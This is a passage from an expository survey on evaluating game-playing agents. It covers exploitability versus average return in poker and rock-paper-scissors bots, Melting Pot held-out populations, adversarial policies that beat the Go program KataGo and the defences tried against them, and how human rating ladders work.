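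| Bot | Population return | Rank by return | Within-population exploitability | Rank by exploitability (1 = least exploitable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Phasenbott | 232 | 3 | 112 | 17 |
| Halbot | 212 | 4 | 176 | 18 |
| Russrocker4 | 172 | 8 | 530 | 35 |
| Shofar | 152 | 11 | 17 | 4 |
| Markovbails | 111 | 21 | 18 | 5 |
| Randbot | 0 | 27 | 1 | 1 |

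Greenberg and Iocaine Powder, which each won one of the competitions, have high returns and are hard to exploit. Below them, the two rankings differ. Russrocker4 has the eighth-best return but loses 530 points to one bot in the pool. Randbot, which throws at random, is the hardest to exploit but earns nothing.

Lanctot and colleagues combine the measures by subtracting exploitability from return. On this score, Phasenbott drops from third to seventh and Halbot from fourth to fifteenth. Weighting the two equally is a reasonable default because they use the same units, but someone who expects hostile opponents would want to give exploitability more weight.

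A few very weak bots strongly affect an agent's average score. In tests of Chinchilla, a family of DeepMind language models, each model predicted the opponent's next throw, and the agent played the throw that beats it. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, had a population return of 201, which would place it sixth among the bots. It won more than 800 points against each of six predictable bots, which together supplied two-thirds of its total. Without them, its average would be 79. The smallest model, with 400 million parameters, averaged 110 over the whole pool but −13 over the other 37 bots. Whether it wins on average therefore depends on whether a leaderboard includes six bots that almost any attentive player can beat.

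The exploitability figure also depends on the pool, because a bot's worst opponent in the pool may not be its worst possible opponent. Lanctot and colleagues checked this by training eight learning agents against each bot and taking the best result. On average, a bot's worst loss within the pool was about 75% of its worst loss to any of these learners. The figure is therefore a useful estimate that takes little compute, but adding a single well-chosen bot to the pool could raise it sharply for any entrant.

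The benchmark also tests generalization. A learning agent that practised against the whole pool averaged about 220 points against it. When the researchers trained the same kind of agent against 33 bots and scored it only against the other 10, its average across 50 different splits was 120–130, more than 40% lower. Having fewer practice opponents may account for some of the drop.

This makes some of the benchmark's results hard to compare. The best learning agent, which practised against all 43 bots and a copy of itself, had a return of 258 and an exploitability of 11, just behind Iocaine Powder on the combined score. Chinchilla had lower scores, but it had never practised against any of the bots. Agents that learned only by playing others of their own kind had returns of 18 or less. The least exploitable of them played much like Randbot. That strategy is sensible for an agent playing a copy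 of itself, but it gains nothing against Rockbot.

### What a pool of weak players rewards

Researchers can measure this missed profit exactly in small poker games, because they can calculate both an equilibrium strategy and the best response to any fixed player. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) used Kuhn poker, which has three cards, and Leduc Hold'em, which has six cards and two rounds of betting. Its agent reads a record of earlier hands against the same opponent, so it can change its strategy once it recognizes a weakness. The agent trained against strong past versions of itself, a varied set of other past versions, and handwritten weak players, including a maniac that nearly always raises, a calling station that always calls, and a folder that nearly always gives up.

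The researchers then scored the agent against the weak players from training and against new weak players with different habits. The table shows average winnings per hand in Leduc, in big blinds, the standard unit of betting. The last row shows the most that any strategy could win from each player, averaged across players.

| Strategy | Weak players from training | Held-out weak players |
|---|---|---|
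| AlphaExploitem | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| AlphaExploitem without the record of earlier hands | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Equilibrium strategy | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Best response to each player | 1.53 | 1.92 |

Against either group of opponents, AlphaExploitem wins more than twice as much as the equilibrium strategy. Without the record of earlier hands, it wins only about half as much as it does with it, so much of its advantage comes from adapting to each opponent.

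AlphaExploitem generalizes to players it didn't train with, but less completely than its average winnings suggest. Murgoci and colleagues conclude that it exploits unfamiliar players as well as familiar ones, and its winnings against the two groups do look equally good. But the held-out players are easier to exploit. The agent took 72% of the available winnings from the players it had trained with and 60% from the held-out players. In Kuhn poker, the shares were 94% and 49%. Average winnings against different pools of players aren't on the same scale.

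AlphaExploitem exploited weak players while losing little to equilibrium play. In Leduc, its average result against an equilibrium strategy was slightly below the zero that two equilibrium players average against each other. A loss this small rarely matters on a leaderboard. If AlphaExploitem lost 0.05 big blinds per hand to equilibrium players, it would still rank above the equilibrium strategy in any pool where more than about 7% of opponents resembled the weak players from training.

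However, breaking even with an equilibrium player doesn't show that an agent is hard to exploit. An equilibrium strategy limits its own losses but doesn't adjust to exploit an opponent's weaknesses. In Kuhn poker, it wins nothing on average from the maniac or the nit, an overcautious player that bets only with a king, although a best response would win 0.25 per hand from either. An adaptive agent may also have a weakness that a fixed one lacks, since an opponent could play like a maniac for a while and then exploit the agent's adjustment. All but one of the test players kept to one strategy, and the exception switched between two on a fixed schedule. Murgoci and colleagues list opponents that change strategy among the conditions they haven't properly measured.

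### Background populations kept out of training

The held-out poker players and the 17 held-out agents used to test AlphaStar each served a single experiment. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) turned the idea into a benchmark in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. They wanted an equivalent of the test images in image recognition, which developers use for scoring but never for training. Such tests take a lot of work to build for games, because each new environment is almost a new computer game. Leibo and colleagues avoided most of that work by keeping the environment and changing the players in it.

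Melting Pot calls the environment a substrate, meaning the map, the objects and the rules. Developers can train their agents in the substrate for as long as they like. For the test, the benchmark adds a background population of agents that the developers' agents have never met. A substrate together with a background population is called a scenario, and the first version had more than 80 of them. The agents under test form the focal population, and their score is the average return per focal player:

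Score = (1/m) × Σ E[R_i], summed over the m focal players

R_i is the total reward of player i, and E is the average over many games with players drawn at random from the two populations. The background players' rewards don't count.

In the substrate Clean Up, for example, players earn rewards by picking berries, but the berries stop growing if a nearby river gets too dirty. Cleaning the river helps everyone but takes time away from picking. A group that trained together might settle into a routine in which some agents always clean. The same agents could do badly among strangers who never clean, or who already clean enough.

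For this reason, scenarios also vary the proportions of focal and background players. In resident mode, the focal players are the majority, which tests whether their habits survive contact with a few strangers. In visitor mode, they are the minority and have to fit in with the background population. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a maker of self-driving cars that can't know in advance whether its cars will be rare or common on the roads. A separate mode uses copies of one agent for every player. It helps diagnose failures but doesn't test generalization, because it includes no strangers.

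Tests of standard training methods revealed weaknesses that training scores had not shown. Agents trained to maximize the whole group's reward often coped worse with unfamiliar players than agents trained to maximize their own reward. A leaderboard that scored each group only among its own members would have hidden this, because training for group reward improves cooperation within the group. The result still depends on which unfamiliar players the researchers chose, but the developers' agents had no chance to prepare for those players.

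*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) kept the protocol, and researchers still use it. *Beyond the high score* (2025) analyses the entries to a Melting Pot contest. The contest put scores from different substrates on a common scale, where 0 matches the worst of a set of baseline agents and 1 matches the best. An entrant's score therefore depends on the baselines as well as on the background population. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) reports tests of cooperative agents in a two-player mining game with three official Melting Pot bots that were kept out of training. Testing with three partners can reveal a complete failure to cooperate with strangers, but it covers only a few of the ways a partner might behave.

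*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) extends this concern with generalization to agents built on language models. Five of Melting Pot's original authors worked on the project, which involved a contest.

### A check that found little dependence

Unlike some other comparisons, *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) did not find that a model's results depended on which opponents it faced. It rated ten language models on 18 competitive games, including Werewolves, Rock-Paper-Scissors and bargaining. The models met in a balanced tournament, which gave about 3,700 pairwise comparisons per model.

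In the first of the check's two parts, the researchers sorted each model's opponents into those rated more than 30 Elo points above it, those within 30 points, and those more than 30 points below. They then compared the model's actual win rate against each group with the rate its rating predicts. Some models had no opponents in one or two groups, which left 25 comparisons. In 21 of them, the actual and predicted rates differed by no more than 2 percentage points.

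He and colleagues recalculated each model's rating three times, using only its results against the top three, the middle four or the bottom three models. The new ratings differed from the originals by 8 points on average, on a leaderboard where ratings range from 922 to 1,122. With roughly 1,200 comparisons against three opponents, sampling error alone could produce a difference of about that size. They conclude that a model's rating depends little on which opponents it faces.

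Opponents still affected the results. When GPT-5-mini played the werewolves in Werewolves, it won 89% of games against the other models and 37% against villagers that were also GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini was the strongest villager and the strongest model overall, so a large drop is unsurprising. The check supports the narrower claim that in this tournament an opponent's effect on the result depended mostly on its strength, which a rating can take into account.

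Grouping opponents by strength can hide differences in style, though. One example is a pool containing the cycle of R, S and P from the earlier sections and M, which narrowly beats all three. In a balanced round robin, R, P and S have equal ratings, so P and S both belong to R's group of similarly rated opponents. R beats S 80% of the time and P 20% of the time, which averages to the predicted 50%. M's rating is 35 points higher, and R's predicted 45% win rate against it is also correct. The first part of the check would therefore find no error, even though the ratings mispredict three of the six pairings by 30 percentage points.

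The same thing could happen with Alpha-Kitten's top 20. Even the playoff winner won only 54.5% of its games, which puts it about 30 rating points above its average opponent, so most of the cycles would be among agents in the same group.

The way ratings are calculated also makes some of the agreement automatic. A Bradley–Terry fit makes each agent's predicted total wins equal its actual total, so a model's prediction errors across its groups of opponents must cancel out. GPT-5-mini is more than 30 points above every other model, which puts all its opponents in one group, so the match between its predicted and observed win rates, both 68%, was nearly guaranteed. For each of the other nine models, the results in all but one group determine the result in the last. At most 15 of the 25 comparisons could therefore have independently disagreed with the ratings. The second part of the check is less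 affected by this, but it also divides opponents by strength.

Combining 18 games can also hide effects, because if one model does unusually well against another at bluffing and unusually badly in Werewolves, the two cancel in the total. He and colleagues' results suggest that the games differ enough for this to matter. The ranking from the economic games is almost unrelated to the overall ranking (Spearman correlation 0.04), while the ranking from hidden-role games such as Werewolves closely matches it (0.96). Qwen3-1.7B came last overall but first in three of the 18 games.

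The existing data would allow a stricter check, because each of the 45 pairs of models has about 400 comparisons, enough to detect a pair whose result differs from its prediction by 10 percentage points. The pool also contains four Qwen models, three Gemma models and three GPT models, so the researchers could remove one family at a time and see whether the remaining models keep their order. Neither test could show how the ten models would do against a kind of opponent that isn't in the pool.

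## Searching for an opponent that wins

Testing an agent against a new pool of opponents can reveal a weakness only if one of them exploits it. To measure worst-case robustness, researchers instead keep the agent's strategy fixed and search for the opponent that beats it by the most. In games too large to compute this opponent exactly, the result depends on how long they search and how much of the agent's strategy they can see.

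### Exact best responses

Finding a best response to a fixed strategy is a single-player problem, because the other side's behaviour doesn't change. The calculation works backwards from the end of the game. At each decision, it uses the probability that the agent holds each possible hand, given everything the agent has done so far.

A single poker decision shows how to calculate a best response. There are 2 chips in the pot, and the agent bets 1 more. The agent is equally likely to have been dealt a weak hand or a strong one, and the responder's hand beats only the weak ones. If the agent bets with all its strong hands and half its weak ones, two-thirds of its bets come from strong hands. Calling then loses 1 chip two-thirds of the time and wins 3 chips the rest of the time, an average gain of a third of a chip, so the best response is to call. If the agent instead bets with all its strong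 hands and only a quarter of its weak ones, calling loses 0.2 chips on average, so the best response is to fold. The calculation uses the value of the better choice to evaluate the preceding decision, and repeats this step back to the first move.

Poker bots swap seats after every hand, so their exploitability is an average over the two seats:

Exploitability = (B₁ + B₂) / 2

B₁ is the best response's average winnings per hand when the bot sits in the first seat, and B₂ is the same figure for the second seat. Any advantage that one seat has over the other cancels out.

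Rudolph and colleagues calculated exact values of this kind for games with up to 27 million situations. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which all bets have fixed sizes, has about 9 × 10^17 states, so a computer that examined three billion of them per second would need ten years. In 2011, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, cut this to about a day with four changes:

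1. They followed the game as an onlooker would see it, with both players' cards hidden. The bot can't see the responder's cards, so its probabilities are the same for all 1,326 hands the responder might hold, and the program has to look them up only once.
2. They sorted the hands by strength, so the program didn't have to compare every possible pair at the end of the game. This made the comparisons 7.7 times faster.
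3. They combined deals that differ only in which suit is which, leaving a tree 21.5 times smaller. This works if the bot also treats such deals alike.
4. They divided the game into 24,570 parts that separate processors could solve. One processor would have needed 76 days, but 72 processors needed just over one.

Johanson and colleagues used this method on bots from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The table gives their results in milliblinds (thousandths of a big blind) per hand. For scale, a strong professional aims to win at least 50 per hand, and a bot that folds every hand loses 750.

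| Bot | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

Rockhopper was the top-ranked bot in the competition, but its exploitability, the amount a best response would win from it, was 300 milliblinds per hand. That was more than twice the exploitability of Hyperborean.IRO, which lost to Rockhopper by only 3 milliblinds per hand. Bots with better head-to-head results did tend to be less exploitable. Littlerock was worst on both measures, and the Spearman correlation between the two rankings of all seven bots is 0.71, although chance could produce a value that high with so few bots. The four bots with the best head-to-head results were within 7 milliblinds of each other, but their exploitability ranged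 from 135 to 300.

PULPO was the second most exploitable of the seven, but it won the competition's bankroll event, which rewards total winnings against all entrants. Unlike the others, it didn't aim for an equilibrium. It always chose the same action in the same situation, which made it easier to exploit but helped it win more from weak opponents. Johanson and colleagues conclude that low exploitability isn't enough to win a competition.

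Their method also revealed a kind of overfitting. Full Texas hold'em was too large to solve directly, so most developers solved a simplified version that treated similar hands as identical. As the solver ran, its strategy kept getting closer to an equilibrium of the simplified game, but the strategy's exploitability in the full game fell quickly and then slowly rose. A developer who measured progress only in the simplified game would have missed that rise.

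### Local best response, step by step

In no-limit Texas hold'em, players can bet any number of chips they have, so the game has more than 10^160 decision points and an exact best response is out of reach. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, proposed a cheaper substitute called local best response. It plays ordinary hands of poker against the bot but has an advantage that no ordinary opponent has. For any situation, it can ask how likely the bot would be to take each action with each possible hand. It works as follows:

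1. At the start of a hand, it treats every pair of cards that the bot could hold as equally likely.
2. After each of the bot's actions, it multiplies the probability of each pair by the chance that the bot would take that action with it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The result is the bot's range.
3. On its own turn, it goes through every way of dealing the remaining cards and calculates w, its chance of beating the range if nobody bets again.
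4. It values a call at w × pot − (1 − w) × cost of calling.
5. For each bet size b that it may use, it calculates f, the chance that the bot would fold. It then removes the folding hands from the range and recalculates its chance of winning, w′. The value of the bet is f × pot + (1 − f) × [w′ × (pot + b) − (1 − w′) × (cost of calling + b)].
6. It takes the action with the highest value, or folds if no value is above zero.

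For example, if the pot holds 100 chips, there is no bet to call, and local best response has a 40% chance of winning, checking is worth 40 chips. A bet of 100 would win only 25% of the time against the hands that call. If the bot folds half its range, the bet is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (0.25 × 200 − 0.75 × 100), or 37.5 chips, so checking is better. If the bot folds 60%, the bet is worth 50 chips, so local best response bluffs and immediately wins money from the bot for folding slightly too often.

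Lisý and Bowling estimate a bot's exploitability from the average winnings of local best response against it over 100,000 hands. Local best response follows the rules of poker, so it can't win more on average than the true best response. Its average winnings are therefore a lower limit on the bot's exploitability.

This limit can be far too low, because local best response ignores all later betting. Against a bot that always calls, the true best response waits until all the cards are on the table and then bets everything if it is ahead. With 200 big blinds at stake, this wins about 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response bets everything as soon as it is a slight favourite, so it wins only 34. Lisý and Bowling got a more accurate estimate, 49, by letting it bet only in the last two of the four rounds.

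### What the no-limit bots lost

DeepStack, a later poker program, calculates a new strategy at every decision by looking a few actions ahead and using a neural network to estimate the value of what follows. The competition bots of the time stored a complete strategy for a simplified game with grouped hands and a few bet sizes, and matched each real situation to the closest one in that game. In *DeepStack*, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) compared the program with those bots by running local best response in four settings. The table shows how many milliblinds per hand local best response won, with negative numbers for losses.

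| Bot | Fold or call only | Call, fold, bet the pot or bet everything, last two rounds | 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 56 bet sizes, second round only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (2014) | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 | 983 |
| Slumbot (2016) | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 | 1,227 |
| Act1 (2016) | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 | 847 |
| Full Cards | −424 | −536 | 2,403 | 1,008 |
| DeepStack | −428 | −383 | −775 | −602 |

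Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the 2016 competition. The winner, Baby Tartanian8, wasn't available for testing. Each of the three competition bots in the table lost more than 3,000 milliblinds per hand in at least one setting, over four times what it would have lost by folding every hand. Programs that calculate during play, as DeepStack does, have since replaced bots of this type. The results are still a clear example of how little a tournament can reveal about the worst case, since the margin in every match among the top three was under 24 milliblinds per hand.

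Most of the bots' losses appeared even when local best response used only two bet sizes, which their simplified games almost always included. Grouping similar hands was therefore a larger problem than handling unfamiliar bets. Full Cards, an experimental bot that doesn't group hands at all, beat local best response in that setting. But it had learned only those two bet sizes, and it lost heavily when local best response used others.

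Moravčík and colleagues report that Slumbot and Act1 were within 20 milliblinds of each other head to head, but that Act1 was about 1,300 less exploitable according to local best response. That gap depends heavily on the setting, and is 115, 1,423, 461 and 380 in the four columns of the table. When Lisý and Bowling also tried 56 bet sizes in all four rounds, the order reversed, with Slumbot losing 763 and Act1 losing 2,429. Act1 still looks less exploitable when the bots are compared by their largest losses, but those losses are only lower limits on exploitability, so a better search could reverse the order again. It is safer to conclude that two bots can nearly tie head to head even though both can lose several thousand milliblinds to another opponent.

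DeepStack's results need similar caution, because a bot can beat local best response comfortably and still be exploitable. Full Cards beat local best response by 536 milliblinds per hand when both used Full Cards' own bet sizes, yet a full best response limited to the same bets would win 90 from it. The evidence for DeepStack is better because it also won in the settings with unfamiliar bet sizes, where Full Cards lost. But Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated search might still find a weakness.

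### Learning a best response

Local best response relies on rules of thumb that apply only to poker. For other large games, Timbers and colleagues train a neural network to beat the agent. The agent's strategy is fixed, so it is effectively part of the game, and the network can learn by trial and error. Before each move, the network searches ahead, using the agent's strategy to estimate which hidden cards the agent holds.

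In games small enough to calculate a best response exactly, the method came close to it. Against agents trained by reinforcement learning, it won 93% of what a best response would win in Leduc poker and 97% in Liar's Dice. But it was much slower, taking 150 seconds in Leduc, where the exact calculation takes 30 millionths of a second.

Timbers and colleagues also compared the learned response with local best response against very simple players in a version of Texas hold'em. Against a player that always calls, the learned response won 69% of the available amount and local best response won 99%. Against a player that acts at random, the learned response won 99% and local best response won 65%. Local best response assumes that nobody bets again, which is how the caller behaves, but fully exploiting the random player requires planning several steps ahead. A ranking of these two players by measured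 exploitability would therefore depend partly on which method the researchers used.

The method sometimes fails completely. Timbers and colleagues trained their own copy of the chess program AlphaZero and saved versions of it along the way. The learned response beat a version saved after 50,000 training updates but none saved after 100,000 or more. The researchers suspect the learned response never won a game against the later versions, so it had no wins to learn from. Even the fully trained program was far from perfect, since it couldn't beat the chess engine Stockfish on any setting above level 5. In Go, the same method learned to beat a strong program no matter how much that program searched.

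Every approximate method thus gives only a lower bound on exploitability, and that bound depends on the searcher's budget and access. An opponent that inflicts a large loss proves that the agent has a weakness, but if the largest loss found is small, the agent may be robust or the search may have been poor. The table compares the methods, including the attack on the Go program KataGo described next.

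| Method | What the searcher can see | Reported cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact best response, limit poker | Complete strategy | 76 processor-days | Exact value |
| Local best response, no-limit poker | Action probabilities for every possible hand | Up to 8 hours per 1,000 hands | Lower limit |
| Learned best response, chess and Go | The agent's strategy, during the search | 68 specialized chips for a day | Lower limit |
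| Attack on KataGo | The network's output for any position | 2,223 GPU-days | Lower limit |

### Attacks on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set out to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opponent, called an adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary had what they call gray-box access, meaning it could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see the network's internal values. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access.

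The training resembled self-play, except that the adversary always faced KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

The first adversary exploited a scoring rule. Under the computer rules that KataGo used, an area doesn't count as a player's territory if it contains enemy stones, even stones that human players would agree are dead. The adversary left such stones in KataGo's areas. When KataGo passed, apparently far ahead, the adversary passed too, which ended the game with the adversary ahead on points. The adversary was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Timbers and colleagues' learned response had exploited the same kind of scoring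 to beat their Go program.

Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost its next 1,000 games. They trained a second adversary against this patched version. The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops only one move before the capture. Training the second adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

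The table shows how often this adversary beat the unpatched KataGo. A visit is one step of the search that KataGo runs before choosing a move, so more visits mean a longer search.

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits would take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The last two win rates come from only 50 games each, so they could be off by about ten percentage points. Even so, more search clearly helped KataGo but did not make it safe.

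The adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs. KataGo beats professionals and would easily beat those amateurs, so the three form a cycle. Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning top model predicts few cycles at the highest skill levels of a game like Go, but the search programs they sampled probably did not include an opponent trained to beat one particular program. Cycles may be rare among agents built to play well and still be easy to create on purpose.

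Adding the adversary would barely change a leaderboard that averages results. If KataGo won 99% of its games against each of 99 opponents, adding the adversary to the pool would lower its average to 98%. Nash averaging can give the adversary too much weight. In a pool of only KataGo, the adversary and an amateur, all three would score 50%.

### Defending KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. This stopped the existing adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, using about half the compute of its original training, and it won 47% of games against the same version with 4,096 visits.

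In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had more than twice as much training on ring positions. They also ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and a new adversary then trained against KataGo. Finally, they replaced KataGo's neural network, which analyses the board in small patches, with a transformer, in case the network's design caused the problem. The table shows how new adversaries did against each defence.

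| Defended program | New adversary | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last adversary of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Adversary trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
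| Transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where the rule against repeating positions stops KataGo from recapturing. Training this adversary took 6% of the compute used for the program it beat. All the other adversaries in the table used rings, which differed in size and in the stones inside them. These differences are minor to a human player, and the same defence works each time. KataGo seems to have learned to defend against particular rings without learning the general defence.

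The arms race shows the difference between robustness to earlier adversaries and robustness to new ones. With at least 16 visits per move, the program after each round could usually beat every earlier adversary. It still lost to new ones, including a separately trained adversary that had never met any of the intermediate versions and used less than 5% of the defended program's compute. A leaderboard that included all the earlier adversaries in its historical pool would have ranked the final program as highly robust.

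The defences gave some protection. The separately trained adversary won only 4% of games when the program had 4,096 visits, even after long training, whereas the original adversary had beaten the undefended KataGo almost every time at that level. The arms race had only nine rounds, largely because finding each attack took so much compute. Training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the defender. AlphaStar's exploiters were similarly compute-intensive. Tseng and colleagues suggest that attacks needing less compute would allow training against many more of them, and that this might eventually make a Go program fully robust. They found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, but none of the three defences withstood an attacker that could adapt.

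The transformer result shows that the original network design isn't the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays itself may never have reason to build or attack such rings. They didn't train a Go program in a varied league to test this. Training against past opponents alone may not be enough, since exploiters in the Pokémon study also beat an agent trained by double oracle.

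### When the worst case matters

The main objection to all these measurements is that the worst case is too contrived to reveal much about ordinary play. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before them. In poker, Johanson and colleagues think an opponent who doesn't know a bot's complete strategy is unlikely to win as much as the best response does. In 2015, professionals beat Claudico, another bot that solved a simplified game, by 91 milliblinds per hand over 80,000 hands. That is a heavy defeat by human standards but a small fraction of what local best response won from similar bots.

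The objection is strongest for a single event in which the entrants can't study each other beforehand. The usual reply is that many programs don't compete under those conditions. A frozen program plays the same way after every loss, so an opponent that can play it repeatedly can find a weakness and keep exploiting it. The attacker doesn't always need special access either. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned the ring attack from game records and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The adversary program also won 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two strong programs it had never trained against. These rates are low, but the adversary chose its moves by predicting KataGo's.

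The reply is more convincing for Go than for poker. The ring attack is a general plan that a person can remember and use against many programs. Local best response wins by recalculating the probability of every possible hand after each action, which requires knowing exactly how likely the bot is to take each action with each hand. An opponent at the table could only estimate those probabilities roughly after playing many hands, often without seeing the bot's cards. A small weakness that is easy to learn and copy may therefore harm an agent more in practice than a much larger one that can be exploited only with full access to the agent.

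An agent that changes strategy during play can still be exploitable. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) describes a program that runs an equilibrium solver a little longer before each move and then plays the solver's current answer. Each answer can be part of an equilibrium, but the answers may belong to different equilibria, and together they can form a strategy that is easy to exploit. Schmid therefore proposes judging such programs over a series of games against an opponent that is trying to beat them. Tseng and colleagues suggest another option, a defender that keeps learning while an attacker learns to beat it, but they haven't tested one.

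Tseng and colleagues also propose reporting, alongside the win rate, how much compute an attacker needs, whether extra search lets the program recover, and whether a human would make the same losing mistake. An attack that uses 5% of a program's training compute is a realistic threat to a program that anybody can download, while one that uses more than the original training may only show that someone has built a stronger player. These results depend on the best attack found so far, so a later attack that needs less compute could make a program that looked safe look weak, even though the program has not changed.

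## What human ladders measure

A human ladder is a continuous rating system for the players of one game. AI developers have put agents on ladders because the opponents use strategies that no developer selected. An agent trained mostly against other programs has never played against these people, so a ladder is a demanding test of generalization. It is a weaker test of worst-case performance, because few ladder opponents are trying to beat that agent in particular.

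### How a ladder chooses opponents

Chess sites and esports games use software that pairs waiting players with similar ratings, allowing a wider gap if nobody suitable is available. A player who keeps winning gains rating points and meets stronger opponents until they no longer win more often than they lose. Most regular players therefore win about half their games, however good they are, so only their ratings distinguish strong players from weak ones.

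Many esports ladders use a hidden rating to choose opponents and show players a rank instead. StarCraft II's ladder, which runs on Blizzard's online service Battle.net, has seven leagues, from Bronze to Grandmaster, based on a match making rating (MMR). Ladders often run in seasons. The operator may pull ratings towards the middle or require a few placement games at the start of each season, so early-season ratings are less reliable than later ones.

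The chess sites Lichess and FICS typically give every new player the same starting rating, according to *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, and record how uncertain each rating is. A newcomer's rating is very uncertain, so the first few results change it a lot.

Matching players by rating makes games more even, but it keeps some players from meeting opponents that would beat them. For example, a ladder would almost never pair KataGo with the adversary that beats it, because that adversary loses to amateurs and would have a low rating.

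### Why one rating can mean different strengths

Chess sites rate fast and slow games separately, and esports ladders often have separate regional servers. Each of these pools has its own rating scale. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* compared the ratings of people who play both on Lichess and in tournaments run by the International Chess Federation (FIDE) or the United States Chess Federation. The relationship was nearly linear, so players mostly ranked in the same order in each system, but their ratings had to be converted from one scale to another.

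Rating gaps also differ in meaning. When both ratings are as certain as Battle.net allows, its model gives player i this chance of beating player j:

P(i beats j) = Φ((r_i − r_j) / 568)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A 400-point lead gives a 76% chance of winning on Battle.net, but a 91% chance under the Elo formula used in chess.

Even within one pool, ratings drift as players come and go. In the simplest Elo system, the winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so the total changes only when somebody enters or leaves. Ratings can inflate when a player loses points and then quits. If ten players are all rated 1,500 and one loses 200 points to the others before quitting, the remaining nine average 1,522, although none of them has improved. Ratings can deflate when newcomers improve. If an eleventh player joins at 1,500, gets better and takes 200 points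 from the original ten, the average of those ten falls to 1,480, although they play as well as before.

FIDE acted against deflation in March 2024 by raising standard ratings below 2,000 by 40% of their distance from 2,000. A player rated 1,500 went to 1,700 without playing a game. If that player's rating was higher in 2025 than in 2023, part of the increase came from this adjustment.

In esports, the game also changes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained its agent, OpenAI Five, while Valve, the publisher of Dota 2, kept updating the rules, maps and playable characters, called heroes. OpenAI moved the agent to a new version eight days before its match against the world champions. An earlier update changed a hero called Lich so much that OpenAI removed him from the set the agent could play (OpenAI, 2019).

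An agent that stops training falls behind with every game update. In a Reddit Q&A hosted by team member nadipity, OpenAI's Dota team said this was the main difficulty with keeping OpenAI Five open to the public.

Game updates complicate comparisons between versions of one agent. OpenAI reports that the April 2019 version of OpenAI Five won 99.9% of games against the version from August 2018. Those games used the newer rules, which the older version had never trained on. OpenAI acknowledges that this favoured the newer version but had no other way to compare them.

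### Cycles in human chess

A ladder rating has the same difficulty with cycles as any other Elo-type rating, so it matters how common cycles are among human players. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* looked for them in a collection of more than a billion games from Lichess and FICS. It took equal samples from each month of Lichess games and built a table of results as follows:

1. Divide the rating scale into bands and treat each band as if it were one player.
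2. For each pair of bands, average the results, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and giving games with White and Black equal weight.
3. If a pair has no games with one of the colour assignments, use the result that Elo predicts.
4. Treat any average above zero as a win, and count the rock–paper–scissors trios that include each band.

Cycles were most common between ratings of about 1,300 and 1,700 and rarer at lower and higher ratings. This pattern held in every year studied and on both sites. Sorting the bands into layers, as Czarnecki and colleagues did with programs, gave a similar shape. Most players are also rated between 1,300 and 1,700, and the study suggests that many get stuck there because they have to learn to counter so many different styles.

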